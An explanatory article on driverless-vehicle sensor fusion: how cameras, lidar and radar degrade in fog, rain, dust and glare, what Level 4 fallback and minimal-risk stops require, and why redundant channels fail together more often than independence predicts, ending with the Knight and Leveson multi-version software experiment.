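# Sensor fusion, diverse redundancy and degraded-mode operation in driverless vehicles

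## What a driverless vehicle senses and what it must do when sensing fails

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer does all the driving and nobody on board has to watch the road. The computer relies on sensors, usually cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves). In a process called sensor fusion, software combines their readings into one estimate of where the road, other vehicles and people are.

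Any of these sensors can break, and each works badly in some conditions. This matters less in an ordinary car, because the driver can still see the road. A driverless vehicle has only its sensors, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will keep track of its surroundings after losing some of them, and what it will do when it no longer can.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and color of the light that reaches it, so it is the sensor used to read street signs and tell a red traffic light from a green one. Because the image is flat, distances can only be estimated geometrically, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of vehicle sensor faults. Software might, for example, compare the views from two cameras or work from how large a car appears. A camera also needs an external light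 source, such as the sun, a street lamp or the vehicle's headlights.

A lidar supplies its own light. It sends out laser pulses and measures how long each one takes to bounce back. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, so the distance is:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) has hit something 30 meters away. Millions of these measurements make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surfaces around the vehicle. It shows the shape of a pedestrian as well at midnight as at noon, but it doesn't show color, so a traffic light looks the same whichever lamp is on. Lidars that time pulses also don't measure speed directly, so software has to calculate it from how the points move between scans.

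Radar measures speed directly. It sends out radio waves, in cars usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and picks up the echoes. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo slightly, just as an approaching siren sounds higher than a departing one. At 77 gigahertz, a car closing at 10 meters per second shifts the echo by about 5,100 hertz. Radar can therefore measure speed from a single frame of data, while other sensors typically need several (Waymo, 2021). Darkness and low sun don't affect radar, and bad weather affects it less than it affects a camera. However, radar echoes carry no color or lettering, and they outline objects more coarsely than lidar does. Waves that bounce off more than one surface can also produce "ghost" targets, objects that aren't there.

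Because the sensors differ, one can correct another. In an example from Waymo (2021), a stop sign in a camera image might be a real sign, a reflection in a shop window, or part of an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar can help determine which it is, because the point cloud will show whether a sign-shaped object is standing at that spot.

A sensor that can correct another can't always replace it. If every camera facing a junction fails, lidar and radar can still locate the cars in it, but they can't detect the color of the traffic light. Counting the types of sensor on a vehicle therefore overstates how many backups it has for tasks that only one type can do.

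### The sensors on Waymo's current vehicles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Its *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public rides in the Ojai, a boxy passenger vehicle and the first to carry Waymo's sixth-generation driving system. According to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026), Waymo has since opened the Ojai to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco and has about 300 of them in commercial service.

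Waymo's sixth-generation sensor set has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), plus microphones that pick up sirens. *A look under our trunk* (Waymo, August 2026) also lists 13 cameras, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* gives the same counts for all three sensor types on the Ojai.

Where the sensors point matters as much for safety as how many there are, because a patch of road that only one sensor covers has no backup. On Waymo's vehicles, the sensors' fields of view overlap all the way around, out to as much as 500 meters. Waymo said in February 2026 that short-range lidars cover the same area close to the vehicle as the cameras. This lets software attach an accurate distance to what appears in the camera image, which matters most when a car door swings open or a pedestrian is walking right beside the vehicle. Lidar and radar are supposed to fill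 in where something limits a camera's view.

The 500-meter figure applies to the sensors as a set, not to each one, and their overlap probably decreases with distance. Waymo's 2021 account of its earlier self-driving trucks suggests this. The truck's system uses camera and radar data to detect slowing traffic from far off and begins to brake, and detailed lidar data helps refine the response as the truck gets closer. If the Ojai works similarly, it has fewer kinds of sensor to rely on at the far edge of its view than nearby. Waymo is also describing its own design, and the number of sensors doesn't show how much the vehicle can still detect when one is missing.

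### Level 4: no driver to fall back on

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly called J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for automated driving. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on who drives and who provides the fallback, which is the response when driving can't continue as before.

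At Levels 1 and 2, which cover driver assistance, the human is always the driver. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature. Someone who stops watching the road while using it is still the driver under SAE's definitions, but is neglecting that role. If a sensor ices over, the feature can reasonably sound a chime and switch itself off, because someone is in the driver's seat to hear it.

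A Level 3 system does all of the driving while it is on, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system has to provide its own fallback, because no human has that duty. It drives only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day it was designed for. Waymo's passengers can sit in the back seat, and Waymo says they don't need to know how to drive. A Level 5 system would also provide its own fallback, but without a restricted operating domain.

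According to FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows an international standard, the fallback is needed when the vehicle has left its operating domain or when a failure affects the driving. A Level 4 system must then bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's law on approving fully automated vehicles, defines this condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving that gets the vehicle there is called the minimal-risk maneuver.

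Under the EU law, a remote operator can help the vehicle but must not drive it. The operator can tell the vehicle to begin a minimal-risk maneuver or, while it is standing still, confirm a maneuver that the system has proposed.

Where the vehicle should stop is harder to specify. Draft guidance for United Nations rules on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, calls for the vehicle to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop in its own lane, on the shoulder, somewhere off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. These places carry very different risks. For example, other drivers can still run into a car that is stable and stopped in a live traffic lane.

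The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gave examples of failures that can keep a vehicle from reaching the shoulder. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the vehicle may be physically unable to get there. Stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is then the best any driver, human or automated, could do. If the vehicle instead hits a deer and loses critical sensors, the engine and steering still work, but the system stops in the lane because it can't detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. In that case, a system with working sensors would have reached the shoulder.

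The Stanford analysis counts the deer case as a failure of the driving system, even though the system did the best it still could. J3016 is more lenient because it lets the minimal-risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system failure. The argument for a stricter standard is that the lenient one is circular. If the minimal-risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, any system that can stop in its lane meets the Level 4 requirement, and Level 3 and Level 4 are no longer distinct. The analysis therefore proposes separate terms for the stop a system can attain in its present state and the stop one should expect of it.

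The stricter reading seems better for judging sensors. Under it, a vehicle's failure to reach the shoulder doesn't count as bad luck if more redundant sensing would have let it get there. Even so, according to the Stanford analysis, not every stop in a lane shows bad design.

### Faults and performance limits

A sensor can perform inadequately even when it isn't broken. Safety engineers treat broken sensors and inadequate performance under different standards, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

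ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. According to Possenti and colleagues, a fault may produce an error, which is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the part stops doing what its makers intended. A dead pixel in a camera is a fault, and the false dark spot in the image is an error. If the camera software can then no longer deliver a usable picture, that is a failure. Frozen data streams and misaligned sensors are also faults.

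ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. The usual example of such a performance limit is a camera in dense fog, which produces a nearly useless image even though its lens, chip and software are all working. The EU law similarly uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any system fault, including missed detections and disturbances such as rain or sunlight.

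Some researchers, including Possenti and colleagues, use "fault" loosely for both defects in a sensor and outside conditions, such as fog, that limit it. The distinction matters because the two need different remedies and different methods of detection. A second camera of the same model is a good remedy for a dead pixel but doesn't help in fog. An electronic self-test may find a broken chip, but a camera in fog can pass every test of its electronics. Outside conditions can also cause defects. Hot weather, for instance, can make a lidar's calibration drift.

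### Redundancy, and what defeats it

Someone with an early flight sets two alarm clocks. This is redundancy, having more than one means of doing the same task. If both clocks plug into the wall, a power cut in the night silences both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more parts meant to back each other up.

Replacing one of the clocks with a wind-up model provides diverse redundancy. The clocks now work on different principles, so a power cut stops only one of them. But if the traveler misreads the ticket and sets both alarms for an hour after takeoff, both clocks will work perfectly and the traveler will still miss the flight.

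A more careful traveler also asks a friend to phone at six and buys a ticket that is valid on the next flight. The call matters only if the alarms fail, and the ticket only if the call fails too. Defense in depth is the use of successive protections like these, each meant to work if the one before it fails.

Low sun can dazzle two identical cameras at once, while a lidar beside them can keep working because it senses the scene differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for using cameras, lidar and radar together partly for redundancy, and the different physics of the three sensors supports that argument. The sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply, a computer, or software that misinterprets all their readings in the same way. Their different physics doesn't protect against a mistake made after their data are combined.

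### From sensing to stopping

If a stone cracks the lens of a forward camera while the vehicle is moving, sensor fusion continues to combine data from the remaining sensors. If their coverage overlaps enough with the camera's, the estimate of the road ahead may hardly change.

Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor it is or what is wrong with it. Masking helps for the next few seconds, but the vehicle needs a separate way to detect the damage. Otherwise, it will continue as if it still had a backup that it has lost.

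Once the system detects the loss, it can restrict how the vehicle drives. The EU law lists a lower top speed, minimal-risk maneuvers and remote help among the possible responses. Continuing to drive under tighter limits, such as a lower top speed, is called degraded mode. A vehicle can also restrict its driving when its sensors work but something blocks their view. In Waymo's 2021 account, the vehicle slows down before a blind curve so that it never goes faster than its view of the road allows.

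If restricting the driving isn't enough, the vehicle has to stop. Backup computers and brakes are there for this, but the vehicle also needs working sensors to reach a safe place such as the shoulder. If the system is slow to detect sensor damage, the vehicle may only be able to stop in its lane.

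## How rain, fog, dust and glare affect cameras, lidar and radar

Weather can greatly reduce what a vehicle's sensors detect without damaging them. How much each sensor loses depends mainly on its wavelength and on the size of the particles in the air. Cameras record visible light, which has a wavelength of about half a micrometer (0.0005 millimeters). Automotive lidars typically use infrared light at 0.905 or 1.55 micrometers. Fog droplets are about 1 to 40 micrometers across, so they scatter both kinds of light strongly. A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimeters, at least a hundred times the width of a fog droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost unhindered. Rain affects radar more, because many raindrops are over a millimeter across.

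### Cameras

Fog reduces the contrast of an image in two ways. Droplets scatter away some of the light coming from an object, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a gray veil over the scene. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a large set of simulated drives in fog, use the standard formula for both effects:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−σd)

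I is the light that reaches the camera, J is the light that would reach it in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. The distance to the object is d, and the extinction coefficient, σ, measures how much light each meter of fog removes. These quantities are related by I − A = (J − A) × exp(−σd). An object stands out only because its brightness differs from that of the fog around it, and this difference shrinks exponentially with distance.

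Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which an object's contrast has fallen to 5% of its clear-air value. Under this formula, that distance is about 3/σ, because exp(−3) is about 5%. Fog with a visibility of 50 meters has a σ of about 0.06 per meter, so each meter of fog removes about 6% of the light.

The formula assumes daylight. At night, an unlit object is visible only by the vehicle's headlights, so the light crosses the fog twice. Droplets just in front of the vehicle also scatter part of the beam back at the camera, which is why high beams help little in fog.

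Glare can saturate a camera's pixels, which register only so much light in one exposure and give the same maximum reading for anything brighter. A red traffic light just below a low sun can therefore disappear into a patch of solid white. A shorter exposure may make the traffic light visible again, but it also darkens the shadows, where a pedestrian might be. Some of the sunlight also scatters inside the lens and lowers contrast across the rest of the image.

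Water and dirt on the lens cover can degrade a camera's image more than water in the air. A falling raindrop crosses the image in a fraction of a second, but a drop on the cover stays in place and bends the light, distorting the same patch of the image frame after frame. Mud blocks the light. Possenti and colleagues also list condensation, which can fog the whole lens.

### Lidar

Fog reduces a lidar echo to exp(−2σd) of its clear-air strength, where σ is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the target. The factor of 2 appears because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Even in clear air, the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance.

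Fog droplets near the sensor also reflect part of each lidar pulse, and because they are so close, their echo can be stronger than the echo from a car farther away. When this happens in the lidar simulation that Panwar and colleagues used, the fog's echo replaces the car's, and the point cloud shows a point in midair in front of the vehicle.

Lidar models differ widely in how often they report points in empty air. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, published in 2022, compared three models outdoors. A Blickfeld lidar began to do this when visibility fell below 2,500 meters, which is haze rather than fog. An Ouster lidar began below 800 meters, and a Velodyne lidar almost never did it. Fog test results for one lidar therefore may not hold for another.

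Lidar at 0.905 micrometers kept its normal performance much better in bad weather than lidar at 1.55 micrometers, according to *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging*, a 2022 review. But fog droplets scatter both wavelengths strongly, so a vehicle with one lidar of each kind would have little diversity against fog.

### Radar

Engineers usually state radar losses in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. A loss of 3 dB leaves half of the signal's power, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB leaves a hundredth.

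The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes formulas for how much fog and rain weaken radio waves. In fog, the loss is proportional to the mass of liquid water in the air:

fog loss (dB per kilometer) = K × water content (grams per cubic meter)

The loss of a radar signal in fog, in dB per kilometer, is a coefficient K multiplied by the grams of liquid water in each cubic meter of air. K depends on the frequency and the temperature, and is about 3.15 at 77 gigahertz and 10 °C. According to ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), thick fog with a visibility of about 50 meters typically holds 0.5 grams of water per cubic meter, so the loss is about 1.6 dB per kilometer.

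For rain, ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives a power law:

rain loss (dB per kilometer) = k × R^α

R is the rainfall rate in millimeters per hour. At 77 gigahertz, k is 1.132 and α is 0.7177 for horizontally polarized waves. Very heavy rain of 50 millimeters per hour therefore weakens the radar signal by about 18.8 dB per kilometer, about 12 times the loss in thick fog. Even this loss is modest over the short distances that matter to a car.

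Both formulas describe only how the signal weakens. Rain also reflects radar waves back to the sensor, and the 2026 review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that these echoes can cause more false alarms.

Water or dirt on a radar's cover can weaken the signal much more than rain, fog or dust in the air. Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, put water, standardized test dust and mud on a plastic plate and measured how much signal passed through at 76 to 81 GHz. Three milliliters of water weakened the signal by more than 20 dB where the water was thickest. A 2-millimeter layer of fresh, wet mud weakened it by about 8 to 16 dB. Most of that loss disappeared after the mud had dried for ten minutes in an oven at 42 °C, which suggests that the water in the mud caused most of the loss.

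These losses are for a single pass, but a radar signal passes through its cover twice. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a two-way loss of 12 dB, or 6 dB each way, halves the range at which the radar can detect an object. Every sample of fresh mud weakened the signal by more than 6 dB per pass. The test probably overstates the harm from plain water, because the plate lay flat, while water runs off the upright covers on a vehicle. Mud sticks to those covers, which is one reason vehicles need ways to detect and clean dirty sensors.

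The ghost targets that radar reports in highly reflective surroundings are a separate problem, which clear weather doesn't prevent.

### A worked example: fog with 50 meters of visibility

With σ at 0.06 per meter and the ITU fog formula for 77 gigahertz, the three sensors keep the following shares of their clear-air signal:

| Distance to object | Camera contrast | Lidar echo | Radar echo |
|---|---|---|---|
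| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 99% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% | 98% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 96% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 93% |

At 50 meters, the camera keeps about 5% of its contrast (exp(−3)) and the lidar about 0.25% of its echo (exp(−6)). The radar signal loses only 0.16 dB over the 100-meter round trip. For rain, the ITU formula gives a radar loss over the same path of 1.1 dB at 25 millimeters per hour (77% of the echo remains), 1.9 dB at 50 (65%) and 3.1 dB at 100 (49%).

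The camera and lidar columns measure different things, so the 20-fold difference at 50 meters doesn't mean the camera performs 20 times better. Lidars have plenty of signal to spare at short range. A fairer test is to take an object that a sensor can just detect at 200 meters in clear air and find how far away the sensor can detect it in bad weather. If the lidar's echo has to stay above a fixed threshold, its range in this fog drops to about 31 meters. A radar with the same clear-air range would reach about 193 meters in the fog and about 146 meters in rain of 50 millimeters per hour.

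A better lidar would gain little range in the same fog. One with a clear-air range of 400 meters would reach only about 39 meters, because the fog weakens the signal exponentially with distance, which soon offsets any extra power. These estimates leave out false echoes, which further degrade lidar's performance.

### Measurements in fog

In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a lidar loses an object among the echoes from fog. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 meters from a lidar in an outdoor parking lot and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. Their lidar recorded the whole returning signal, whereas ordinary lidars report only the strongest peaks, typically two or three per laser ray.

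In moderate fog, where echoes from the cars kept 40 to 70% of their clear-air strength, the car's echo was among the three strongest for 65.8% of the rays aimed at the cars, but was the strongest for only 26.4%. In the thickest fog, where echoes from the cars kept less than 40% of their strength, the car's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of rays.

These signal losses are mild compared with those in the worked example. A lidar can evidently miss much of a car long before the car's echo becomes too faint to detect, because it registers stronger echoes from the fog instead. The percentages refer to rays, however, and software may still recognize a car from a third of its points. Machine-made fog right in front of a car is also patchier than most natural fog. Better processing might recover some of the weak echoes that ordinary lidars discard, since many of them are still present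 in the full signal.

In *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026), a test vehicle with two lidars on its roof drove toward a stationary car in heavy fog on a closed track, starting more than 50 meters away. Across six scenarios, the detection software first detected the car at 27 to 47 meters. It sometimes missed the car altogether or reported an object where there was only fog, and its confidence scores did not indicate these errors. The lidars were an older 32-channel model, and at least one drive dates from November 2021, so current sensors may do somewhat better.

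Lee's study also shows why visibility figures from different papers are hard to compare. It converts σ to visibility with the constant 3.912, citing a 5% contrast threshold, but 3.912 is the constant for a 2% threshold, and the constant for 5% is about 3.0. Fog with 50 meters of visibility at the 2% threshold has only about 38 meters at the 5% threshold.

In a controlled comparison using simulated camera images, Panwar and colleagues measured how well software detected vehicles in clear weather and fog. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with both misses and false detections lowering the score. Software trained on clear images scored 0.69 in clear weather and 0.27 in fog with 50 meters of visibility. After training on foggy images, it scored 0.65 in the same fog. Much of the initial loss therefore came from the software's unfamiliarity with foggy images rather than from missing information. Such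 training may help less with real cameras, because electronic noise can hide faint outlines that remain visible in simulated images.

The same study shows that adding a sensor unaffected by fog doesn't necessarily make up for the poorer performance of the others. Adding radar to a system with cameras and lidar raised its score in dense fog only from 0.655 to 0.663. The simulated radar faced forward and covered less than half of the vehicles to be found, which probably limited the gain. Panwar and colleagues left fog out of the radar simulation because they considered its effect negligible, so their result doesn't show how real radar performs in fog.

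Experiments in real fog and smoke support the use of radar. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review of radars that measure height as well as distance, direction and speed, finds that fog and smoke affect lidar more than other sensors. In dense smoke, systems that tracked their own movement with lidar alone drifted badly, while those that combined lidar with radar did better.

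### Measurements in rain

Rain generally reduces visibility less than fog, even when there is more water in the air, because a given mass of water blocks less light as a few large drops than as many small ones. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* cites a drop in lidar visibility from 2 kilometers to 1.2 kilometers in light rain of 2 millimeters per hour, but 1.2 kilometers is still well beyond the few hundred meters a vehicle's lidar has to cover.

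*Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, published in 2023, tested lidar on one stretch of road in artificial rain of 10 to 40 millimeters per hour and in fog with visibility of 150, 100 and 50 meters. Detection got worse as the rain or fog got heavier and as the distance grew.

Artificial rain has its own limits as a test. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) presents data from a German outdoor track where sprinklers rained on the space between the sensors and their targets. The rain could cover 112 meters at 10 mm/h, but only 56 meters at 25 mm/h and 28 meters at 50 mm/h. By the ITU formula, a radar signal would lose 1.1 to 1.3 dB crossing the full length and back in all three cases. The heaviest setting was therefore hardly a harder test for radar than the lightest, and none of the settings reproduced a cloudburst along a whole street.

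The rainfall rate stated for a test can be wrong. According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), test facilities often set the rate by water flow or choice of nozzles, and calibration studies have found that the actual rate can differ from the setting. Drop size also affects how much light a given amount of rain blocks.

Recordings from public roads avoid artificial rain but give researchers less control over conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) compared lidar detection in clear and rainy scenes from nuScenes, a widely used public collection of recorded drives. The "rain" label doesn't indicate intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Falling rain may therefore explain little of any difference in detection between the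 two groups.

### Airborne dust

Dust scatters light much as fog does, but a truck on a dry shoulder can raise a dense cloud of it in a second or two, and the cloud may cover one lane and leave the next one clear. Weather reports don't help predict these clouds.

Dust can hide obstacles from lidar or be mistaken for an obstacle itself. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes tests in which airborne dust kept a lidar from detecting the objects behind it. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) warns that software may mistake a dense cloud for an obstacle and trigger emergency braking. Braking for every cloud risks a collision from behind, but a vehicle can't safely ignore every cloud either, because it could hit something inside one.

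Some of the information that lidar loses in dust can be recovered. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) tested a lidar at a construction site, with traffic cones and a mannequin behind a dust cloud. When the lidar reported only the strongest echo from each pulse, most of the point cloud was dust. Switching to the last echo, which comes from the farthest surface the pulse reached, recovered many of the points behind the dust. The remaining dust gave very weak echoes, so a filter could remove faint points without removing the cones and the mannequin.

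Cones are made to be conspicuous, but on a public road a person in dark clothing might return an echo as faint as dust, and the filter would remove it. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes tests that instead used radar data to decide which lidar points came from dust. This seems safer in principle, because it doesn't depend on how brightly the hidden object reflects laser light.

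Dust in the air should have little effect on radar. The grains in Kang and colleagues' test dust were less than 0.2 millimeters across, a small fraction of the radar's wavelength. A thick layer of dry dust on the radar's cover weakened the signal by up to 3 dB. Kang and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the radar's range by 10%, but their rule for converting signal loss to range gives about 30%. They thought a layer that thick was unlikely to build up on an upright cover.

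There is much less evidence on dust than on fog. In 2021, *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* described research on how sand and dust clouds affect automotive lidar as immature compared with similar research on radar. In 2022, *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* found no dust data in several well-known public driving datasets, including nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. The construction-site test is a useful demonstration, but a test at one site can't show how often a vehicle would miss a pedestrian in the dust beside a highway.

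### Which sensors can back each other up

Fog droplets weaken cameras and lidar at the same time, so the two sensors are a much less diverse pair in fog than at night. A safety calculation that treated their failures in fog as independent would be too optimistic. On Waymo's current vehicles, thick fog degrades all 17 cameras and lidars together, and beyond a few tens of meters the vehicle has to rely mainly on its six radars.

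Radar can follow a moving car through fog that hides the car from every other sensor, but it shows only coarse outlines and no color, so it can't fully replace the other sensors. In such fog, radar makes it easier for a driverless vehicle to avoid a collision while slowing down, but it doesn't provide enough information for normal driving.

Lidar and radar back each other up in darkness and glare because neither needs outside light. Sunlight contains the wavelengths that lidars use, but optical filters block most sunlight. Lidar and radar cannot back up cameras on tasks that need color.

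The table lists the effects of each condition. The fog and rain figures are for an object 50 meters away, and the dust entries are based on the least evidence.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lamps | Works normally | Works normally |
| Glare or low sun | Saturated pixels and low contrast | Little affected | Works normally |
| Thick fog (50 m visibility) | Keeps 5% of contrast | Keeps 0.25% of echo; false points nearby | Keeps 96% of echo |
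| Very heavy rain (50 mm per hour) | Lower contrast; drops on the lens | Weaker echoes; some false points | Keeps 65% of echo; more false alarms |
| Airborne dust | Lower contrast | Hidden objects and false obstacles | Probably little affected |
| Water or wet mud on the cover | Blurred or blocked image | Weakened or blocked pulses | Loses about 8 to more than 20 dB each way |

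## Why two sensors rarely fail independently: the probabilities

In fog, a camera and a lidar often miss the same pedestrians. The simplest calculation of the benefit of redundancy omits these shared misses, and the resulting error can be very large.

A channel is a chain from sensor to decision that can do a safety task, such as braking for a pedestrian, without the other chains. Suppose two channels each miss a fraction p of pedestrians. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other, the fraction missed by both is p². If each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, for example, 1 in a million is missed by both. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, has used this kind of multiplication to argue for its design with two separate channels.

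Multiplying the channels' miss rates also seems to save a great deal of testing. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour. In one of its examples, a vehicle has separate camera, lidar and radar channels and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the channels fail independently, at least two of them will miss the same pedestrian in about 11 of every million encounters. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same figure, 100 times as many.

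### What changing conditions add

The saving depends on independence, which breaks down when some conditions are harder than others. Let θ_A be channel A's miss rate in one particular condition, such as dense fog, and θ_B channel B's miss rate in that condition. Suppose the channels do fail independently within each condition, so that both miss at a rate of θ_A × θ_B. Averaging over all conditions then gives:

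P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the two channels' average miss rates. The last term is the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if both miss rates tend to be high in the same conditions, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

This result comes from research on software. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985) that separately written programs can fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. In their model, both programs have the same failure probability θ on any given input, so the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion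 software* (1989) to programs written by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard.

For a vehicle, an invented example with two kinds of weather shows how large the extra term can be:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Each channel misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Dense fog | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| All encounters | 100% | about 1.1 in 1,000 | about 100 in a million |

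The true joint miss rate is about 83 times the 1.2 in a million you get by squaring the average miss rate, 0.0011, even though the channels are independent within each kind of weather. This is because 91% of each channel's misses happen in fog. If one channel has just missed an object, the vehicle is probably in fog, and the chance that the other channel has missed it too is about 9%, compared with the average of 0.11%.

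Keeping the vehicle out of dense fog would cut each channel's average miss rate by a factor of 11, but the joint miss rate by a factor of 10,000. Weather limits can therefore improve a redundant system far more than they improve each sensor alone.

The example also understates how often both channels miss a pedestrian together, because it treats all fog as equally difficult. Some fog is thicker, and some pedestrians wear dark clothes or stand half hidden behind a parked van. Each of these differences can raise both miss rates at once, which adds to the covariance.

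### Choosing a second channel

The formula also shows how to choose a backup. Suppose one channel has the fog problem described above, and a designer can pair it with any of four others:

| Second channel | Its miss rate in clear conditions | Its miss rate in fog | Both miss, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness in fog | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Equally good in both | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 1.2 |
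| Better in fog | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Poor in both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 220 |

The first three have the same average miss rate, so comparing averages would rank them as equal. Designers hope to get the second from radar, because fog hardly affects its signal. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) likewise argues that designers should judge redundancy in general by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

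The third pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller showed is theoretically possible. Counting on this would be unwise, because Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

The last row shows that diversity can't make up for a poor enough channel. The backup there is unaffected by fog, but it misses one object in five, so the pair does worse than two channels with the same weakness.

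Designers seldom know θ for every condition. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* addresses this problem for a system with one software channel and one hardware channel by deriving a cautious upper limit on joint failure from the software's average failure rate and the way the hardware's difficulty varies. A crude limit of this kind is easy to calculate. If channel B never misses more than 1 object in 10, even in the worst conditions, it can't miss more than a tenth of the objects that channel A misses. In the fog example this gives a limit of 110 in a million, close to the true rate of 100. The calculation doesn't assume that the channels are independent overall, but it does require designers to find the worst conditions, which is difficult.

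### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model with one extra number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that are common-cause failures. For two similar channels:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Two channels can fail together from a shared cause or by coincidence. If each channel fails 1 time in 1,000 and β, the share of failures that have a shared cause, is 5%, shared causes produce 50 joint failures in a million and coincidence produces 0.9. The total is about 51 times the rate expected if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same β would leave the rate at about 50 in a million, because a shared cause would make the third channel fail too. Separating the channels better would reduce joint failures more.

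In the fog example, β is about 9%. This single number is convenient, but it doesn't show that nearly all the joint misses happen in 1% of encounters. A β estimated from driving in Phoenix could be much too low for San Francisco, where fog is common.

### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence used software rather than sensors. In N-version programming, introduced in 1978, several teams separately write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Its proponents hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

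Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students, 9 from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

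The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those as well. If these two had failed independently, they would have failed together less than once on average.

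Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programs compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

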